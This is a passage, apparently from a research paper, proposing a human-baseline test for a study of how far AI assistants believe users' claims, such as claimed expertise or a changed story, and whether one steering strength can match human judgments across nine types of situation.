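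None of this would show that people rely on others in the same way. In Lasnier and colleagues' study, people only checked the pairs and the judge's verdicts, and nobody answered the users in the assistant's place. Researchers could test this by showing the conversations to people with relevant experience, such as mechanics for the question about the bolts, and asking which of the two replies they would send. They could then compare people and models on each of the nine types of situation. If people believed users who claimed expertise but doubted those whose story had changed, while a model believed both equally, no single steering strength would make the model match people in both situations.
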